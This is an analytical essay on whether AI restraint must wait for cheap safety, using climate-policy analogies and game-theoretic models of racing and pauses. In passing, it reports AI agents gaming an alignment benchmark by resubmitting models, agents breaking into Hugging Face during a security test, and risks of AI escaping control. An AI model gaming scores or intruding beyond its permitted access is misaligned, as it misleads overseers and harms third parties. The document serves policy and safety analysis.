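A safe version of frontier AI would provide nearly everything the unsafe version does, including autonomous workers. Suppose a developer could release a new model in six months if it ignored safety, and in nine months if it did the safety work properly. The safety tax is then three months, a delay that a company with close rivals may not accept. If better methods cut the extra work to two weeks, the company would lose most of its reason for skipping it.

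This candidate would address only some of people's fears about AI. Aguirre argues that many of the risks would remain even if developers could make AI reliably do what people want, because a few companies or governments would still control it and many workers could still lose their jobs. Scher and colleagues also suggest that world leaders might want progress on unemployment, misuse and concentration of power before they lift a halt. A safety method that only makes AI controllable would be like the filters on Chinese coal plants, which don't reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

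The two candidates overlap in practice. Aguirre suggests building powerful systems out of many limited parts, some of them ordinary software, so that people can follow what the whole system is doing. He expects this to take more engineering than training one enormous network, so it too has a safety tax. He thinks limits on computing power would help by making the large network less practical. He would also hold developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties, but apply only the usual legal standard to systems that are weak, narrow or passive. Both rules would work more like a carbon price than a solar subsidy, because they would make the dangerous product more expensive without changing the cost of the safe one.

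### The value of being ahead

A kilowatt hour from a solar farm is as useful to a state as one from a coal plant, even if its neighbours build solar farms too. But part of frontier AI's value to a state depends on having better AI than its rivals. MIRI notes that states "don't wish to fall behind their rivals", and Katzke and Futerman (2024) write in *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper on the race to build superintelligence, "Advantage is necessarily relative." A government that wants AI in order to stay ahead of another country therefore gains no lead from a substitute that both can buy.

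Suppose two states each get benefits worth 10 from frontier AI and 9 from tools. If only one of them has frontier AI, it gains another 6 from being ahead and its rival loses 6. If both keep to tools, each gets 9, but a state that secretly builds frontier AI gets 16, so the temptation to cheat is 7. If the tools improve until they are also worth 10, the temptation falls by only a seventh, to 6, because a state would still gain 6 from being ahead. In the ten-state climate example, by contrast, a cheap enough substitute ended free-riding altogether.

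If both states build frontier AI, neither is ahead and each gets 10, the same as perfect tools would have given them without the danger. A good substitute therefore makes an agreement more attractive to both states, even though it does little to stop either from cheating.

Rivalry in energy often favoured substitutes for fossil fuels. German fears of falling behind Japan and the United States, for example, helped the case for solar subsidies. In AI, however, rivals gain most by leading in the dangerous product itself.

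Some of what a state wants from AI doesn't depend on being ahead of its rivals. A hospital that diagnoses cancer earlier is better off whatever hospitals abroad are doing. Katzke and Futerman think several narrow but superhuman systems might bring economic benefits similar to AGI's, and that a state could gain more by spreading AI through its economy than by being first to develop AGI. Some military benefits don't depend on a lead either. Aguirre proposes that the United States spend heavily on provably secure software and tamper-resistant chips, which would protect American networks even if China had the same technology. But tools can't give a state the ability to overpower a rival, and a government that expects superintelligence to do so will see tools as a poor substitute.

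Such a government also has to consider whether it could control what it built. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten the state that made it if it escaped control. The system could give its maker a decisive lead only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is when control would be hardest to keep. They don't estimate how likely a loss of control is, but a state that expects one gains nothing by being first, so it should prefer that nobody builds the system.

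In the example with perfect tools, suppose losing control would reduce the builder's payoff by 100. Building alone is then worth 16 minus 100 times the chance of losing control, compared with 10 for keeping to tools, so it is the better choice only if that chance is below 6%. A government that puts the risk at 20% would not want to cheat, while one that puts it at 1% still would. The reply therefore depends on how strongly governments believe in the danger. It also assumes that the other state is holding back. If the rival is going to build the system anyway, a state faces much of the danger whatever it does. For this reason, Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that a shared catastrophe doesn't deter a race already under way.

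Better safety methods could make an AI race less dangerous but more likely. If they lower the chance of losing control from 10% to 2%, the value of building alone rises from 6 to 14, giving a state that was too frightened to race a reason to do so. Solar panels don't have a similar effect, because they don't make coal plants more attractive.

### Signs that safety is getting cheaper

Some kinds of safety work are already much cheaper than they were. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do the work of alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend. They chose ten common failures, including deception, flattery of the user and leaks of private information. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed ways to retrain a small open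 model, tested them and shared the results. Each attempt could use one chip for about half an hour, and the agents worked for up to two days.

Each method's score was the share of the gap between the original model's behaviour and perfect behaviour that it closed. If retraining raised good behaviour from 40% of cases to 70%, the method had closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from several tests so that failing to improve on any one test made the total zero, and they disqualified methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents reduced all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

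For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers earned $150 an hour. By a rough calculation, five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, not counting the chips, while one researcher's time cost up to $1,200.

The comparison isn't quite fair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try for a better score, although none of the reported methods came from cheating.

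In a further test closer to frontier AI, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. The trained model scored 65% on a test covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. The training used about 2,400 examples, while published methods for other models have used hundreds of thousands. If the result holds more widely, a developer could get most of the way to its usual standard in a few days. But the ten failures are only part of what a developer has to worry about, and the study didn't check whether the improvements survive heavy further training on other tasks.

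Proving that software is free of certain faults has also become much easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude wrote machine-checked security proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. Claude's proofs show that a program won't crash when run from certain starting points. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* adds that they hold for inputs under 64 megabytes and assume a simplified model of the computer.

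These are proofs about ordinary software, not about the behaviour of an AI model. They could still help contain one, since an AI system needs a flaw to exploit in order to break out of a test environment. Aguirre hopes that developers will eventually prove things about AI systems themselves, such as that a person can always switch them off. The difficulty is writing down what to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, a blog post from a company that verifies software, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out that a proof applies only to the model of the system and the requirements it started from. They argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, choosing the right requirements becomes the main obstacle. A requirement like "this system never deceives its user" is much harder to state precisely than "this program never crashes".

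### What safety still costs

Safety can still take a lot of time at the frontier, as OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites this incident and the growing hacking ability of the company's upcoming model, Astra, as reasons for stronger safeguards. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

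In late September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Much of an agent's usefulness comes from persistence, so the safety tax here may include lost capability as well as time. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) describes the decision as a refusal to release the model at all.

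A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, about seven weeks after the announcement. That gap is only a rough measure of the delay, because the new model may have improved in other ways and OpenAI had already spent time and money on the one it dropped. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the same month, confirms that stricter requirements are slowing the company's releases.

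OpenAI also says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and warns that a company holding back alone can fall behind its competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an article on ai-today.org. The company was arguing for common rules at the time, so it had a reason to stress this disadvantage. But it did hold back a model it could have sold, which is better evidence that the disadvantage was real than its later statements are.

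These delays are consistent with the results from the automated researchers. Chen and colleagues worked on known failures that appear within minutes in small models, while OpenAI had a very capable model whose worst behaviour may only appear during long tasks. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures of this kind may take many long experiments to study, so alignment could improve more slowly than capability.

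### Why safety has no cost curve yet

Analysts can plot a cost curve for solar power because they can work out its cost per megawatt hour every year, but safety has no agreed unit of this kind. OpenAI's delay was measured in weeks, the automated researchers' savings in dollars per hour, and the gain from software proofs in years of expert work. None of these is the cost of making a frontier model safe, and there is no standard way to add them together.

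The amount of safety work a model needs also changes. A household can run the same refrigerator on solar power year after year, but OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for Astra because it is better at hacking than earlier models. Suppose meeting a given standard takes ten weeks this year and, with better methods, five weeks next year. If next year's model needs three times as much safety work, the safety tax still rises, from a ten-week delay to a fifteen-week one.

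Unsafe AI is getting cheaper too, whereas solar power was a young industry competing with a mature one, coal. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third every year, which would reduce it to about 1/240 after five years. If the cost of making that model safe fell more slowly than the cost of training it, safety would become a larger share of the total cost.

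Another obstacle is that buyers can't easily tell whether an AI model is safe. A meter shows how much electricity a solar farm delivers, but a model that passes every available test may still behave badly in a situation nobody tested. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated safety research could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then be wrongly confident that they had succeeded, and the cost of safety would appear to have fallen.

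Researchers could measure part of the curve now. They could fix a set of failures and the amount of ability a model may lose, then record each year how much time and money it takes to reach the same score. The experiment by Chen and colleagues has most of these features and could serve as the first point. The benchmarks would need updating as models improved, and the curve would cover only failures people already know how to test for.

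## Whether AI restraint must wait for that alternative

AI safety has no cost curve, so governments can't agree to act once its price falls to a set level. They could still keep developing AI, fund safety research, and agree on limits only once safe systems cost little more than unsafe ones. They could also set a limit now and rely on it to push companies to make safe systems. Or they could act soon because an agreement may become harder to reach and verify each year, a reason that has little to do with the price of safety.

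### The best case for each course

Nobody prominent seems to argue that AI restraint must wait until safe AI is cheap. The idea comes from climate policy, where Pielke argued that cheap clean energy has to come first to make agreements possible. The best argument for waiting is that a government can pay for safety research without a rival's consent. AI agents already do some of this research for much less than people charge, so a limit that froze their abilities might delay the work that would make the limit unnecessary. Restraint also costs more while there is no good substitute, and governments have rarely accepted large costs of that kind for the climate. But the case for waiting holds only if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime.

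*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers how states could restrain AI development first, by capping the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, then raising the cap in steps as conditions for safe development are met. MIRI's draft treaty has a similar aim. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also called for slowing down first. In September 2026 he proposed "pacing the frontier" to give safety research and institutions time to catch up, and several rival chief executives soon supported him. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

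The best argument for this course is that a cap gives developers a reason to make safe systems. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet whatever conditions would raise the cap, much as DuPont resumed its search for CFC substitutes under the threat of regulation. He also warns that companies may satisfy the wording of a condition without making their systems safe. Nobody can test whether an AI system is safe as reliably as chemists could test whether a new refrigerant harmed ozone.

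Existing treaties offer little help with writing such conditions. None that Finke reviewed, including the Paris Agreement and the Montreal Protocol, sets out criteria for ending the whole treaty. He recommends a fixed period of restraint, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, compared with a year under the Paris Agreement. Four months is about how long the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took to construct.

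In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so, and recommends that they soon take fairly cheap steps to preserve that ability. These steps fall short of the halt that MIRI, Barnett's employer, wants. A government could therefore accept Barnett's argument and still put off limiting AI.

### Two firms and a rising safety level

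Fudenberg and Koh's model bears on whether investing in safety would end an AI race without a treaty. Two firms each choose how fast to improve their AI, from a complete pause to full speed. The level of capability that people know how to handle safely rises at a constant fraction g of full speed. If either firm's AI exceeds that level, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

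Suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profit by 6% and lowers its rival's by 3%, and both firms discount future profits at 10% a year. If both race, each firm's profit grows by 3% a year. Suppose also that safety advances at half of full speed (g = 0.5), and that the firms start level with each other and exactly at the safe level. If they pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety does, their profits grow by 1.5% a year without any risk.

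| Yearly disaster rate above the safe level | Value of racing for ever, in years of current profit | Value of pacing for ever | Which plans are stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.5 | 11.8 | Racing |
| 2% | 11.1 | 11.8 | Racing or pacing |
| 4% | 9.1 | 11.8 | Pacing |

A pair of plans is stable, or an equilibrium, if neither firm could do better by changing its own plan. At a 1% disaster rate, each firm prefers to race whatever its rival does. At 2%, both would be better off pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race for ever should race too. If it is ahead and slows to the safe level while the rival catches up, its profit stops growing, because its own progress adds 3% a year and the rival's subtracts 3%. Constant profit is worth 10 years of current profit, less than the 11.1 years' profit from racing. At 4%, racing is worth just 9.1, so a leader gains by slowing down for a while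 even if its rival doesn't.

Fudenberg and Koh give general cutoffs. If α is the proportional gain from a firm's own progress and β the loss from its rival's, then

- racing is an equilibrium if the disaster rate is at most (1 − g) × α;
- pacing is an equilibrium if it is at least (1 − g) × (α − β).

Between these cutoffs, both are possible. (If the danger grows with distance above the safe level, the disaster rate in these formulas is the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable.)

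Faster safety progress favours pacing because a firm that stays at the safe level gives up less growth. At a 1% disaster rate, racing is the only stable plan in the table. If safety advances at three-quarters of full speed, pacing also becomes stable. At nine-tenths, racing is no longer stable. So far, this supports the hope that faster safety progress would end the race by itself.

That result assumes that the danger reaches its full size as soon as capability passes the safe level. If the danger instead starts at zero and grows steadily as capability moves further past that level, Fudenberg and Koh show that racing can remain an equilibrium however close safety progress comes to full speed. When safety progresses faster, firms give up less speed by pacing, but racing also becomes less dangerous because they pull ahead of the safe level more slowly. In the example, racing always remains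 an equilibrium if each year's worth of full-speed progress beyond the safe level adds no more than about 0.4 percentage points to the yearly disaster rate.

Investment in safety could therefore leave both firms racing even though both would prefer to slow down. An agreement could help by giving each firm confidence that the other will slow down too, as with clean shipping fuel.

The model also gives a reason not to wait too long. If capability is already well above the safe level, the firms have to stop and let safety catch up, so they lose growth while the danger continues. At a 2% disaster rate in the example, two evenly matched firms will stop only if safety can catch up within about 21 months, and otherwise prefer to keep racing.

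Pacing is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. A firm can then secretly speed up and gain a lead before its rival can respond. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could shorten the delay.

Safety progress is free in this model and arrives at a fixed speed. Firms can't buy more of it, so the model doesn't show whether a limit would create demand for safe systems. The firms also ignore the harm a disaster does to other people. If they cared about it, pacing would be easier to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, but a government would have to weigh military power as well as profit.

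### A pause between two rival states

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies a 36-month pause in which a leading country and a follower both stop improving their most capable models but continue safety research. The countries are generic, but a proposed pause between the United States and China inspired the paper.

The follower starts six months behind, but if it secretly broke the agreement, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. This is because about four-fifths of the follower's progress at first comes from copying the leader, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes.

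During the pause, both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research goes twice as fast with four times the computing power. A country's own research could therefore double in speed with each year of the pause. By month 12, a secret programme would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and by month 24, 5.7 months, even though the follower's models are still as far behind as on the first day.

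To work out when the agreement fails, Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats and gets away with it receives 3.2, and the country it deceives receives 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the other country restarts its programme and both end up with the racing payoff of 1. With a probability p of being caught in time, a cheat can expect

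3.2 − 2.2p,

which is no better than the 2.5 from keeping the pause if p is at least 32%.

When catch-up takes less time, inspectors have less time to find a secret programme, so the countries must pay for more monitoring to keep p at 32%. Neither country will pay more than 1.5, its gain from pausing rather than racing. At Gan's assumed cost, that buys enough monitoring only if catching up takes at least 6.89 months. Catch-up time falls below this at month 18.9, after which enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth.

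| Case | Shortest catch-up time at which cooperation holds | Cooperation holds until |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 6.89 months | month 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 5.44 months | month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 months | month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 months | it never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.89 months | month 10.9 |

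Equal safety research helps by making the pause safer. Gan's simulation suggests it would cut the risk of catastrophe during cooperation by about a third, which raises the payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. The higher payoff makes more monitoring worthwhile for both countries and gives them less reason to cheat. In the case with cheaper monitoring, the model stops applying at month 31.8, because the pause would end before a country that started cheating then could catch up.

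These months are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan says no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and strategic control, and other reasonable values would move every date. The model also treats overtaking the paused leader as a decisive win. But in his simulation, a leader that restarts on schedule still reaches the final level of capability first, so the follower gains only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. The 32% chance of detection also means that a country that cheated would escape detection about two times in three. A government that insisted on a 90% chance of catching a cheat would have to give up about 5.2 even at the start, when the pause is worth only 1.5 to it.

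The model shows less about waiting than the paper's title suggests, because it counts the follower's catch-up time from the start of the pause. Before then, growing computing power helps the leader too. Under Gan's formula for a follower that doesn't copy, a country that stays six months behind needs the same time to catch up whenever the pause begins. Delaying the pause does harm if the rivals become more alike in the meantime. A follower that is still six months behind and relies entirely on its own research would need only 4.4 months if it had as much computing power as the leader. An agreement could then never start at the main example's monitoring cost, although it could at half that cost.

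One result gives some support to investing in safety first. Gan assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race in his main example, but 80% in the scenario behind his simulations. At 80%, the leader would rather let a cheating follower win than restart the race. The follower knows this, so monitoring can't deter it from cheating. By month 6.1, safety research has made a race survivable enough for the leader's threat to be believable, and cooperation holds until month 10.4. Better safety therefore makes punishment more believable, unlike the cheaper substitute in the ten-state climate model, which made it less so. But if the danger is much lower from the start, with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, both countries value the pause so little that the agreement fails almost at once.

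### What delay costs in each case

The harm from delay was fairly clear in climate policy. While governments put off stronger limits, solar power got cheaper, but more carbon dioxide built up in the air, where much of it will stay for centuries. Delay made the problem worse, but it didn't make coal plants harder to find or solar farms harder to build. Waiting alone didn't make panels cheap either, since some countries had to buy them early.

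Delaying AI restraint may lower the safety tax, because researchers learn more and have better tools. It also allows companies to build more dangerous systems, and it may remove the means of checking an agreement. Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and judges five almost impossible to reverse and another six difficult to reverse.

The most important difference is between training a model and running it. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide, while running the finished model may take only a few. The weights of a leading open model (the numbers that make up the trained model) take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Once a dangerous model exists, a government can't prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy. Closing a coal plant, by contrast, stops its emissions,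 and satellites can confirm that it has closed.

Better training methods also make any limit on computing power less effective over time. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that today needs a thousand times the permitted computation would come under the limit in a little over six years at the slower rate and about 20 months at the faster one. States would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research as well, and Barnett expects restrictions on research to be hard to verify.

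Some conditions for restraint may improve with time. Chip monitoring hasn't advanced much beyond prototypes, and Gan's results suggest that cheaper monitoring could add more than a year to an agreement. Barnett concedes that world leaders would probably reject intrusive inspections today but might accept them if they came to fear a catastrophe, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear weapons. Political support could grow while the technical means disappear. Barnett argues that nobody knows when the loss of technical means would outweigh the growth in support, because there is no visible point of no return.

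This uncertainty is a better argument for keeping options open than for an immediate halt. Barnett recommends that governments find out where AI chips are, require new chips to report their location, and steer small buyers towards renting computing power instead of owning chips. Governments should also keep chip production concentrated in a few places, make developers report what their models can do, and start sharing information with rivals. These steps have drawbacks, especially for small buyers and countries that want their own chip industry. But they are much less burdensome than a halt, and most would be useful even if safe AI became cheap and no halt was ever needed.

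### Writers who compare AI with climate change

Several writers draw lessons for AI from climate policy without taking a position on whether restraint must wait for a substitute. A commentary in Resources, an environmental economics magazine, calls AI "climate change on steroids". It argues that even a small chance of an irreversible global disaster justifies strong policy, and that governments should start immediately because AI's worst risks may be only years away. This is a good reason for urgency, but it doesn't help a government choose between funding safety research and capping computing power. The commentary also claims that AI companies have no incentive to slow down unless the federal government steps in. That seems too strong given Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which companies that fear a shared disaster enough may slow down out of self-interest.

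In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner points out that climate change has billions of emitters, while frontier AI has a handful of companies and perhaps a dozen or two states that matter. Having fewer actors helps with monitoring and may make AI easier to govern, but two rivals can still fail to cooperate, as they do in much of Gan's model. The essay also quotes researchers who think controlling which systems companies build will become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and who want society to put more effort into adapting to AI.

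The same essay says that AI's benefits make restraint much harder to argue for, since AI might help cure cancer and nobody expected that of fossil fuels. That contrast holds for what campaigners could promise, but coal and oil also brought enormous benefits, which is why governments were slow to give them up.

Its lesson about China is less convincing. The essay notes that many climate campaigners dismissed China as an obstacle before it became the world's largest builder of clean energy, and warns against making the same mistake with AI. China's record shows that a rival can change course, but China built solar farms largely for industrial reasons. That is weak evidence that it would give up a valuable technology for an agreement, and the same doubt applies to the United States.

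*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), attributes the ozone treaty's success to scientific agreement about the danger, "identifiable alternative technologies", and money and technology for poorer countries. Having an identifiable alternative is a weaker condition than having a cheap one, and it fits the history of CFCs better. Grey and Segerie don't conclude that AI agreements must wait for such an alternative. They suggest joint research on AI safety, and warn that AI moves faster than environmental problems and affects competition more immediately.

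### What companies and governments accept today

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for four layers of control at each company: internal checks on what its models can do, a team to make sure the checks work, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the document is one page long and that Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

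The accord sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a companion to the paper on pauses, Gan (2026) uses a model of three competing companies to estimate what the accord might achieve. The companies put half their computing power into making models more capable and 5% into safety, and the assumed chance of catastrophe is 75%. If audits led every company to raise its safety share to 25%, the risk would fall only to 54%, because the companies would respond to the lower danger by racing faster. Adding a common rule on speed to the same safety share would reduce the risk to about 4%.

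The model probably exaggerates how much faster the companies would race. It leaves out income from customers, so its companies lose nothing by taking computing power away from them, which real companies would be reluctant to do. The basic point is more secure, because a safety audit leaves a company with nearly as much to gain from being first as it had before. One company slowing down alone wouldn't achieve much either. If it cut its capability research almost to zero, Gan estimates that its rivals would reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk would still be 57%.

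Companies can probably keep to the accord without cancelling a training run. It demands even less than the Paris Agreement, which requires public targets and progress reports. Companies don't have to publish the audit results, so rivals may not get the view of unreleased models that makes pacing easier in Fudenberg and Koh's analysis. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes an earlier American measure, an executive order of 2 June that set up a similarly voluntary review of certain frontier models before their release.

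On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although a parliamentary committee had called for such a law in September.

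The compact is still a proposal, so it doesn't yet require anything of governments. None of its four announced themes is a cap on computing power or on the speed of development, so a state could support them all while its companies continued to race. A promise to keep humans in control would require sacrifices only if governments agreed on what counts as control and stopped companies from building systems without it. Disclosure and independent checks overlap with the undemanding steps that Barnett recommends, and could give governments some practice in sharing information with rivals. But neither the accord nor the compact's announced themes include tracking AI chips, which a later limit on training would depend on.
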